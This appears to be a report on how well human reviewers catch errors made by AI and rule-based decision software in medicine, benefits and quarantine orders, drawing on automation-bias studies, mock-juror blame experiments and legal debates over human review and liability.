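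*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results by radiologists' experience. When the software's suggestion was right, each group rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, the middle group 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%. These figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without a suggestion. The software was also wrong on 30% of the later scans, and a clinic would probably stop using a product with that error rate.

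AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later study that tracked radiologists' eyes as they read mammograms. When the software wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at fewer places and for less time. The bad advice therefore seems to have changed how carefully they searched, as well as what they concluded.

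### Doctors and caseworkers with chatbot advice

More recent trials use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's real recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

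The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second scored 73.3%. The second score averages three faulty cases with three sound ones, so the drop on the faulty cases alone was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants used the chatbot, which was optional.

The experiment closest to a public programme is in *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles charities 45 multiple-choice questions each about who qualifies for food stamps. The 31 caseworkers who worked alone got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion beside each question, and the researchers varied the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%.

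The chatbots' suggestions helped on average, and caseworkers with the best chatbots (96% to 100% accurate) got 76% of questions right. But a wrong suggestion on an easy question cut their accuracy from 75% to about 30%. They also ignored a lot of good advice. Even when every suggestion was correct, they got only 65% of the hard questions right. Their opinion of the chatbot's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with its real accuracy, so they were apparently following or rejecting its advice without being able to tell whether it was right.

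These caseworkers only advise applicants. The government staff who decide claims are better trained in the rules. More than a third of the participants also failed an attention check, but the researchers kept them in the results because real caseworkers are often distracted too.

Some studies found much less deference. *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (2021) found no automation bias in experiments that included 1,345 Dutch civil servants. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Trainees in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sound and 45.3% when it was false. Senior trainees scored 90.7% and 89.3%, so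 the false estimates hardly affected them.

Dratsch and colleagues, by contrast, found that wrong advice misled even very experienced radiologists. The senior trainees may have had an easier task, because they read written descriptions instead of images, and each false estimate was at least 33 percentage points from the sound one. Each level also had only ten trainees.

### When people and software did better together

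*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a field trial with an American child protection agency. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly selected families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would end up in foster care. A statistical model calculated the score from past child welfare records.

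Children in the families with available scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate more families overall. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with scores did better than either the teams or the model would have done alone. The comparison with the model alone is a calculation, because workers took part in every decision in the trial. The researchers did not plant errors in the model's scores, so the trial can't show how many errors the workers caught.

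The main difference from the mammography experiment was probably that the social workers had information the software lacked. The software used past records, while the team also had the caller's new allegation and could ask whether the family's circumstances had changed. A radiologist reads the same image that the program analyzes. The score also came without a recommended action, and several people discussed each case before deciding.

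This suggests that a public health reviewer is most useful when they have a separate source of information, such as the answers Israel's human tracers got by questioning people.

### Tests of remedies

**Explanations.** Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases. Some worked without AI, and the others saw advice from GPT-4, now an old model, in one of three formats. The researchers kept the model's own mistakes in the advice and did not add any.

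| What the radiologist saw | Gain in accuracy over no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the model's errors. It clearly worked better than the list, but doctors rejected wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw almost no explanation. The model was also slightly more accurate when it reasoned step by step. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the model's answers were equally right or wrong in all three formats, the reasoning made no significant difference. A smaller mammography study, *The impact of AI suggestions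 on radiologists’ decisions*, also found that explanations had no significant effect on errors.

Citations can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology doctors 16 questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 mistakes and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

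In 48 cases, the doctor's initial answer was right and the software's was wrong. Doctors kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the software, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The researchers did not assign the supportive-looking sources at random, so harder questions may account for some of this gap. The gap is still a reason for caution about rules like the US device exemption, which assumes that a professional who can see the basis for a recommendation can judge it independently.

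The doctors in Pakistan did worse when given faulty advice, even after a 20-hour course on AI. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the harm. The trainee radiologists' results suggest that years of experience with the task may help more than a course.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters if doctors give their own opinion before or after seeing the AI's. Deciding first should make a reviewer harder to sway. Among 70 US doctors, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors scored 75% without AI.

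The researchers did not plant errors, so the trial does not settle whether judging first helps people resist bad advice. Judging first probably doesn't solve the problem, because the dermatology doctors had also answered first and still gave up a right answer in 17 of those 48 cases. Everett and colleagues also saw signs that the chatbot's supposedly independent opinion drew on the answers the doctor had pasted in.

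The evidence on whether more time helps reviewers catch errors is indirect, because none of these trials randomly gave some reviewers longer than others. The radiologists in the GPT-4 experiment had no upper time limit, but those who saw the list still followed most of its wrong diagnoses. The caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without. A minimum review time might stop officials from approving cases in seconds, but it would not ensure that they used the time to check anything.

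In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT's advice, which contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a traffic-light signal and an accuracy rating for each case. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

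Three other language models produced the ratings behind the traffic light, so the doctors were getting a second automated check. The trial can't separate the effect of this check from that of the general accuracy figure. An agency could use a similar check to choose which cases its staff examine closely.

### How many errors remain after review

Reviewers also introduce errors when they overrule a correct output. Suppose software makes *N* decisions and gets a share *e* of them wrong. Reviewers correct a share *d* of those errors and wrongly override a share *f* of the correct outputs. The number of errors after review is:

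*N*[*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*]

The table shows the result for 10,000 decisions if reviewers catch 60% of errors and wrongly override 1% of correct outputs.

| | Software wrong in 10% of cases | Software wrong in 0.5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 1,000 | 50 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 400 | 20 |
| Correct outputs that reviewers override | 90 | about 100 |
| Errors after review | 490 | about 120 |

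The same reviewers halve the errors of the first system and more than double those of the second. Review reduces the total number of errors only if *e* is greater than *f* ÷ (*d* + *f*), which here is 0.01 ÷ 0.61, or about 1.6%. ArriveCAN's defect affected 0.5% of submissions, although its officers could not have caught the defect because they never saw the faulty field. If a doctor signs denials in batches without reading them, *d* and *f* are both close to zero and review changes almost nothing.

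The experiments give rough estimates of *d* and *f*. In the next table, *d* is the share of cases that people got right after wrong advice, and *f* is the share they got wrong after correct advice. The caseworkers' figures come from the 35 questions on which some of them saw a wrong suggestion.

| Reviewers | *d* | *f* | Error rate above which review helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits caseworkers | 18.5% | 27.1% | 59% |
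| Least experienced radiologists | 19.8% | 20.3% | 51% |
| Most experienced radiologists | 45.5% | 17.7% | 28% |
| Junior trainee radiologists | 45.3% | 22.7% | 33% |
| Senior trainee radiologists | 89.3% | 9.3% | 9% |

These thresholds are almost certainly too high for routine decisions, because the researchers chose difficult questions and participants had to give their own answers instead of approving or rejecting a draft. An official who confirms nearly every order would have a much lower *f*. But only the senior trainees caught more than 60% of the errors, so the first example may overstate how well reviewers perform.

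The formula also treats *d* as fixed, but it probably depends on the error rate. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. As software improves, its reviewers may therefore become worse at catching the errors that remain. Large errors are also not always easier to catch. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, mostly students, to predict pupils' maths results with the help of recommendations. Participants were less likely to adjust the recommendations that were furthest from the truth.

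Choosing which decisions to review can matter more than the skill of the reviewers. Suppose the 10,000 decisions in the second example include 1,000 quarantine orders, and all 50 errors are among them. Reviewing only the orders would leave 20 mistaken orders in place and release about 10 people who should have stayed at home, for a total of about 30 errors, compared with 120 if staff reviewed everything. But if the software had made all 50 errors by clearing infected people, reviewing only the orders would catch none of them and wrongly release about 10 more people, for a total of about 60 errors.

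The two kinds of error also cause different harms. In the first of these cases, review spares 30 people a needless quarantine but releases 10 who may be infectious. A government might reject that trade-off during a dangerous outbreak and accept it for a mild disease. In decisions about nursing care, overriding a correct refusal would cost the programme money, while missing a wrong one could leave a patient without care they need. An agency would need to weight each kind of error before adding them up.

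### How mock jurors assign blame

Reviewers may also consider who will be blamed if they disagree with the software. Researchers study this by asking members of the public to judge invented malpractice cases. 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer, then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

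AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports how participants judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. When the scenario involved no AI, 56.3% sided against the radiologist. That rose to 72.9% when the AI had flagged the bleed. When the AI had also missed it, 50% sided against the radiologist, which is not significantly different from the result without AI.

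Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that when the AI and the radiologist had both missed a bleed, half of mock jurors sided against the radiologist, but only a third did so if they were told how many of the AI's all-clears were false. A body that measures the error rate of the software it deploys could therefore help its staff in court.

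The order of work also affected the verdict in a second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. Mock jurors considered a case in which the AI correctly flagged a brain scan, but the radiologist wrongly decided there was no bleeding and the patient suffered permanent brain damage. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that nearly 75% of 282 mock jurors blamed the radiologist who had read the scan once, after the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. A hospital could thus reduce its doctors' liability by having them also read scans before they see the AI's result, though it is unclear whether this helps them catch the software's errors.

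In an earlier experiment, mock jurors assessed a doctor who chose a dose of chemotherapy after receiving advice from an AI. They judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it, according to Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*. This was especially true if the AI advised standard care, even when that advice turned out to be wrong and harmed the patient.

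Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case together, so they may decide differently. The results are also weaker evidence about claims against the US federal government, which a judge decides without a jury under the Federal Tort Claims Act. But if staff believe that disagreeing with the software is riskier for them than following it, they will probably override it less often, which would lower both *d* and *f* in the formula. Fewer overrides could reduce total errors if the software is very accurate, but a reviewer who is afraid to disagree offers little protection against a bad system.

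## Arguments over making human review a legal precondition

Human reviewers miss many software errors but catch some, and lawmakers may want a person to decide first for reasons other than accuracy. Legal scholars disagree about whether the law should require this. Most of them write about AI, but their arguments largely apply to rule-based programs such as ArriveCAN as well.

### The case for prior review

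A program uses only the facts its designers chose. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, give the example of software that calculates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness can correct the estimate. An Israeli contact tracer could also have asked whether there was a wall between two people.

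Crootof and colleagues also describe MIDAS, a system Michigan's unemployment agency used to look for fraud. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check. If someone didn't reply, it charged them with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of the fully automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed in other ways, and 44% is still a very high error rate, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that review helped. The state settled a class action by agreeing to involve a person in every fraud finding.

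Another argument for human review is that someone should answer for the decision. An official who had the power, information and time to refuse an order can explain it to a court. Nobody at the border decided to send ArriveCAN's false notices, so nobody could give a reason for them.

Supporters also argue that a serious decision about someone should involve hearing from them. The stronger version of this argument is that a decision by software alone treats the person as an object, however accurate it is. A weaker version is that human review matters because the person can give the reviewer information and get reasons in return. Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman found in 2021 that people considered legal decisions less legitimate as AI's involvement grew, though the source of the data affected their views far more.

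But an officer who approves an order after reading a file has not heard from the person it affects. This argument therefore supports contacting that person before the decision, which takes longer than reading the file.

### Whether review makes flawed tools acceptable

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, thinks oversight rules can do harm. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people can't provide the oversight the policies require. He argues that the policies then legitimise faulty tools, because an agency can adopt one by promising that staff will check it. If the tool causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the staff. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he adds that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

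Canada's assessment of ArriveCAN fits this criticism, since the presence of border officers helped justify a lower risk rating. But some reviewers do improve decisions, such as the American child protection teams that had information the model lacked. Green's evidence also supports a less drastic conclusion, that an agency should have to show its reviewers can catch errors, for example by slipping known errors into their queue and counting how many they find.

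Green's own proposal includes such a step. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. In an epidemic, that process could last longer than the emergency, so an agency would need approval for a general plan beforehand. If the rules changed as often as Canada's border rules did, the plan would have to cover rules that did not exist yet.

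### What the person is there to do

Crootof and colleagues object to laws that add a person without specifying that person's role, though they do not argue for or against human review itself. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker adds a human to make up for a weakness in the software, but doesn't consider how the two will affect each other. For example, an official who used to decide cases may now have to watch for rare errors, which people do badly.

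They identify nine roles that a person might have. The examples in the table apply them to quarantine.

| Role | What the person would do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Cancel an order that rests on wrong or incomplete facts |
| Resilience | Take over, or stop the system, when it fails |
| Justificatory | Explain the order to the person confined |
| Dignitary | Give the case a human being's attention |
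| Accountability | Answer for the order if it was wrong |
| Stand-in | Show that the agency has done something about the risks of automation |
| Friction | Slow the system down |
| Warm body | Keep a job that software might replace |
| Interface | Pass information between the public and the software |

Each role requires different powers. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while one who explains decisions needs to understand them but not to change them. Someone who is there only to take the blame needs no power. Any of these people could satisfy a statute that simply requires "human review", so Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state which role the reviewer should serve.

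They also want the law to cover the whole system, including training, workload and the incentives that reviewers face. Many US states require doctors and pharmacists to consult an algorithm before they prescribe or supply controlled drugs. The company behind one such algorithm, NarxCare, says its score does not replace a doctor's judgment. But a doctor who overrules the score risks prosecution for overprescribing, and so may have little practical freedom to disagree.

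The same article criticised the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act for not requiring organisations that use a system to train their overseers or give them authority. The final Act requires both, but it still does not specify whether the overseers are mainly there to correct errors or to protect people's dignity.

### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. According to a definition reprinted by EPIC, a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

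Crootof and colleagues give the example of the *USS John McCain*, an American destroyer that collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. Its new navigation system made it hard to see which station controlled the steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

Public health officials have faced less risk so far. The ArriveCAN plaintiffs are suing the federal government rather than border officers, and the plaintiffs in *Elder* sued the officials in charge. Clinicians face more risk, as do officials under Italy's AI law. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that many failures are outside the reviewer's control, and that British and EU law should account for this to avoid "scapegoating".

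The law could require human review without making the reviewer liable for mistakes. *Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) proposes moving liability to the people who design and deploy AI. Software makers can now avoid liability by blaming a human user, and Tschider would end this by statute. A patient could then sue the maker even if a clinician had approved the output. The EU's new product liability rules allow similar suits over physical injuries.

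Moving liability to the maker alone would not work well for public health, because agencies make many of the important choices, as a government official did for England's breast screening software. A fair rule would have to cover both the maker and the agency.

### Whether the law can require the impossible

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that if people can't perform a task reliably, a regulator who requires it is "effectively mandating a breach of duty". Htin bases the argument on a formula that US courts often use for negligence. Someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution when:

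*B* < *P* × *L*

A precaution is worthwhile if its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of harm (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). Suppose checking a quarantine order takes €5 of an officer's time, and a mistaken order costs the person €1,000. Leaving aside the risk of cancelling valid orders, the check is worthwhile if it prevents more than one mistaken order in every 200 cases.

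This calculation assumes the officer can find the error, but an AI tool may detect a tumour from pixel patterns that no human can see. Htin says the burden of checking such a result approaches infinity, so the formula no longer gives a useful answer.

However, a doctor who fails to do the impossible is not negligent under this formula. A breach would arise only if a statute required effective review even when it was impossible. If the statute placed that duty on the agency, the agency could comply by not using tools its staff can't check. Htin's argument is therefore a better objection to using such tools than to requiring review.

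Requiring human review could seriously harm some patients. A family doctor can't check an automated eye test, and banning the test for that reason would leave some patients with no test at all. By contrast, people reviewing quarantine and benefits decisions can usually check the relevant facts, such as a vaccination date or a person's income, by looking at a document or making a phone call.

### Huq's challenge to a right to a human decision

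Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers four possible grounds for such a right when the state uses machine learning:

- Human decisions might be more accurate across the whole population.
- People have an interest in taking part and giving their reasons.
- The state should consider people individually and give reasoned judgments.
- Machine decisions might have wider social effects, such as shifting power.

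Huq concludes that none of these arguments justifies a general right to a human decision. People also design and train every machine, so a human always takes part, and the dispute is about when.

Automated decisions can be more accurate than human ones. The city of Flint, Michigan, had an effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, it returned to human decisions and found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

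Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that also incorporates due process, privacy and equality. In the usual statistical sense, a score is well calibrated if about 30% of the people given a 30% chance of infection are infected. If only 15% of the people given that score in one town are infected, the score overstates their risk, which is unfair to them even if none of them can prove an error in their own case.

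The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* agrees with Huq that the aim should be better decisions, whoever or whatever makes them. Solove and Matsumi (2024) disagree. They concede that humans often review algorithmic output badly, but argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms cannot yet handle. They also argue that automated decisions give too much weight to whatever is easy to count.

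Huq accepts part of this and would not use machines for ethical or morally charged judgments. How much infection risk justifies confining someone is surely such a judgment. But an agency can make that judgment once, when it sets a threshold, and let software apply the threshold to individuals. Huq also limits machine decisions to areas with enough historical data. There is almost no such data at the start of an epidemic of a new disease, so a machine-learning score would be hard to justify just when an agency most wants speed.

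A right to calibration would also be of little use to someone confined by mistake. Even if a score is perfectly calibrated, 20 of every 100 people it rates 80% likely to be infected will be healthy. A person quarantined for ten days also cannot test a model on thousands of cases. A regulator could, so Huq's right to calibration works better as a standard for supervision than as a remedy for one wrong order.

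The same reasoning can lead to a duty to follow software that outperforms people. Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that superior statistics alone should not oblige doctors in England to use or rely on a tool. Doctors should have this duty only if their institution has validated the tool and they can understand its outputs well enough to judge them. Good average results can hide poor ones for a minority, as the London comparison of eye-screening products showed.

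### Four ways to review quarantine orders

In an outbreak, an infected person can pass on the disease while an official reviews their case. The number of cases may also be enormous. Israel sent about 10,000 quarantine messages a day in the first week after tracking resumed. If each review took ten minutes and staff worked eight-hour shifts, the ministry would have needed:

10,000 × 10 ÷ 480 ≈ 208 reviewers a day

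A half-hour phone call to each person would have taken 625 human tracers. Israel had about 3,000 by early 2021, enough to do this, but it had far fewer when the tracking began.

An invented example makes the designs easier to compare. Software proposes 1,000 quarantine orders of ten days each, of which 400 are mistaken, close to the share of Israelis who appealed successfully. Another 50 are for people who are infected. Review takes a day, and reviewers find three-quarters of the mistaken orders they look at. For simplicity, the example assumes they never cancel a valid order. If review happens only on request, 300 of the 400 people with mistaken orders ask for it.

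| Design | Days of mistaken quarantine | Days infected people spend at large |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 4,000 | 0 |
| Prior review of every order | 1,000 | 50 |
| Review of a random 5% after orders take effect | 3,865 | 0 |
| Review on request within a day | 1,975 | 0 |
| Automatic orders that lapse after a day unless a person confirms them | 1,300 | 0 |

Compared with prior review, the lapsing order adds 300 days of needless quarantine and prevents 50 days of possible infection. A government might accept that for a disease as infectious as measles. If only five of the 1,000 people were infected, the order would still add 300 days of needless quarantine but prevent just five days of possible infection, and prior review would look much better. Prior review also makes more sense if reviewers can finish in an hour. When the decision is to cut home care, waiting a day for review means the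 programme pays for another day of care, but nobody is infected because of the delay.

Review on request takes less staff time because staff look at fewer cases, but it doesn't help people who are too ill to apply or don't know they can. Its benefit also depends on how quickly the review happens. If review took four days, as it sometimes did in Israel, the total would rise from 1,975 to 2,650 days. Tech Policy Press' *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* adds that European law gives people a right to human intervention without saying how to judge its quality.

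Requests are also a poor guide to how well a system works. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq imagines that mostly wealthy parents appeal against their children's correct grades and human reviewers wrongly raise them, so the appeals add errors. Random samples avoid this problem. In the example, a daily sample of 50 orders would reveal the high error rate on the first day, and the agency could suspend the program. If only 0.5% of orders were wrong, the sample would contain an error about once every four days. Sampling barely helps people whose orders are not sampled, but it is the only one of the four designs that could easily include people whom the software cleared, some of whom may be infected.

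The lapsing order resembles what Crootof and colleagues call a safe failure mode, in which the system does something fairly harmless when a person fails to act. The risk of orders lapsing also gives the agency a reason to employ enough reviewers. If staff reached only half the cases in time, 25 infected people would each go free for the other nine days, a total of 225 days. Managers might respond by telling staff to confirm orders in bulk. The agency would therefore have to record what each reviewer looked at, as Canada's Privacy Commissioner recommended for ArriveCAN, and check a sample of the confirmations.

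In the EU, even a one-day automatic order would need a law to authorise it.

### Making institutions pay without proof of fault

Compensation need not depend on whether anyone reviewed the decision. On 19 May 2026, Portugal's National Council of Ethics for the Life Sciences, the Spanish Bioethics Committee and the Italian Committee for Bioethics published *Liability in AI-Driven Healthcare*, a joint opinion on AI in clinical care. They recommended that health care institutions should normally pay. A hospital would be liable for harm that depends on how its AI system worked, either without proof of fault or under a presumption it could rebut. It could then recover money from the manufacturer, but from an individual professional only for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing.

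If a public health agency were liable on the same terms, it would have to pay for mistaken orders even if it had an officer click "confirm" 600 times a day. It would therefore have a reason to find out what kind of review prevents mistakes. Claimants would also no longer have to work out which of several organisations was careless, which was a serious problem in the English breast screening case.

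Claimants would still have to prove that there was an error and that it harmed them, which most of the English women could not do. An agency may also respond less to liability than a company does, because taxpayers bear the cost. Parliament would probably also have to change the law on public bodies' immunity.

Htin prefers negligence to strict liability, which could discourage innovation by making developers pay for rare failures that they could not have foreseen. Htin would presume a developer negligent when its AI caused unexplained harm, unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Berz proposes a smaller change. If a defendant failed to keep or disclose information about how its AI reached a result, the court could infer that the information would have helped the claimant.

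The committees also discuss a no-fault compensation fund, which the World Health Organization suggested in 2021. AI developers, or the companies that finance them, would take out insurance or pay into a fund, and injured patients could claim without proving that anyone was to blame. The committees consider this most useful when harm comes from complex systems that even their developers do not fully control.

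A government could set up a similar fund for people it quarantines by mistake. Justice Amit estimated that people in Israel spent 1.2 to 1.6 million days in mistaken quarantine. Compensating them at €50 a day would have cost €60 million to €80 million. A flat rate would suit people who lost a few days' wages and would never sue. But the agency would not learn what had gone wrong just by paying compensation, and small payments might make a bad system easier to tolerate.

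### The committees' view of human decisions

The three committees want human professionals to make all final decisions about diagnosis and treatment, but accept that a right of approval alone is not enough. If a highly accurate system gives only a diagnosis, a doctor who disagrees and is wrong may be liable, so agreeing every time is safer for the doctor. Under their alternative, "Human-in-the-Reasoning", the software would show enough of its reasoning for a doctor to challenge it as they might challenge a colleague's opinion. In the experiments, though, explanations did not reliably help people to spot errors.

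Their position is also hard to reconcile with eye-screening programmes in which software alone gives the all-clear. The opinion allows highly reliable systems some autonomy in well-defined contexts, as long as human oversight remains constant, but it does not say whether checking a sample of results would count as constant oversight.

According to the committees, liability rules in health care are not yet fully adapted to AI. Of the three countries, only Italy has a national AI law to supplement the EU's. The committees suggest a "liability sandbox", in which regulators, developers and clinicians would test different liability rules in a controlled setting before a country adopted them. These trials could show whether doctors protected from lawsuits rely too much on software, and whether doctors without that protection refuse to use it. The committees' opinion is advisory and does not cover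 quarantine or decisions about benefits.

### Testing, monitoring and the decision to use AI at all

Some errors are easier to find before anyone has to review a decision. Crootof and colleagues point out that risk assessments, performance targets and audits can serve the same corrective purpose as a human in the loop. Htin would require developers and deploying bodies to monitor their systems and report serious failures and near misses to a central database. Once a fault appeared there, other organisations could no longer claim it was unforeseeable. A health agency planning a border app, for example, would have known from ArriveCAN to test what happens when a traveller saves a form and finishes it later.

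Diane Hoffmann, writing for the Petrie-Flom Center, argues that an agency should first ask whether to use AI for a decision at all. The impact assessments that US agencies must carry out for high-impact AI largely assume that they will use it, and focus on reducing the risks. Hoffmann proposes examining five factors:

1. The interests at stake, including who could be harmed and what rights they have.
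2. The nature of the decision, including how far it depends on value judgments and what procedure it requires.
3. The technology's abilities, limits and typical errors.
4. The role of humans, and whether the law allows the agency to give that much authority to software.
5. The legal constraints, such as due process and civil rights law.

If the agency decided that the benefits of using AI for a high-impact decision outweighed the risks, it would then ask for public comment, for instance at town halls or through groups representing the people affected.

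For a score that decides who must isolate, the first two factors would weigh heavily against leaving the decision to AI, because the person could lose their liberty and the agency must balance that against other people's health. The third might favour AI if it was much faster than human tracers and about as accurate. Hoffmann does not say how much weight each factor should have, so two agencies could examine the same score and reach opposite conclusions. They would at least have to publish reasons that people could dispute. The test would also need to cover rule-based programs, not only AI.
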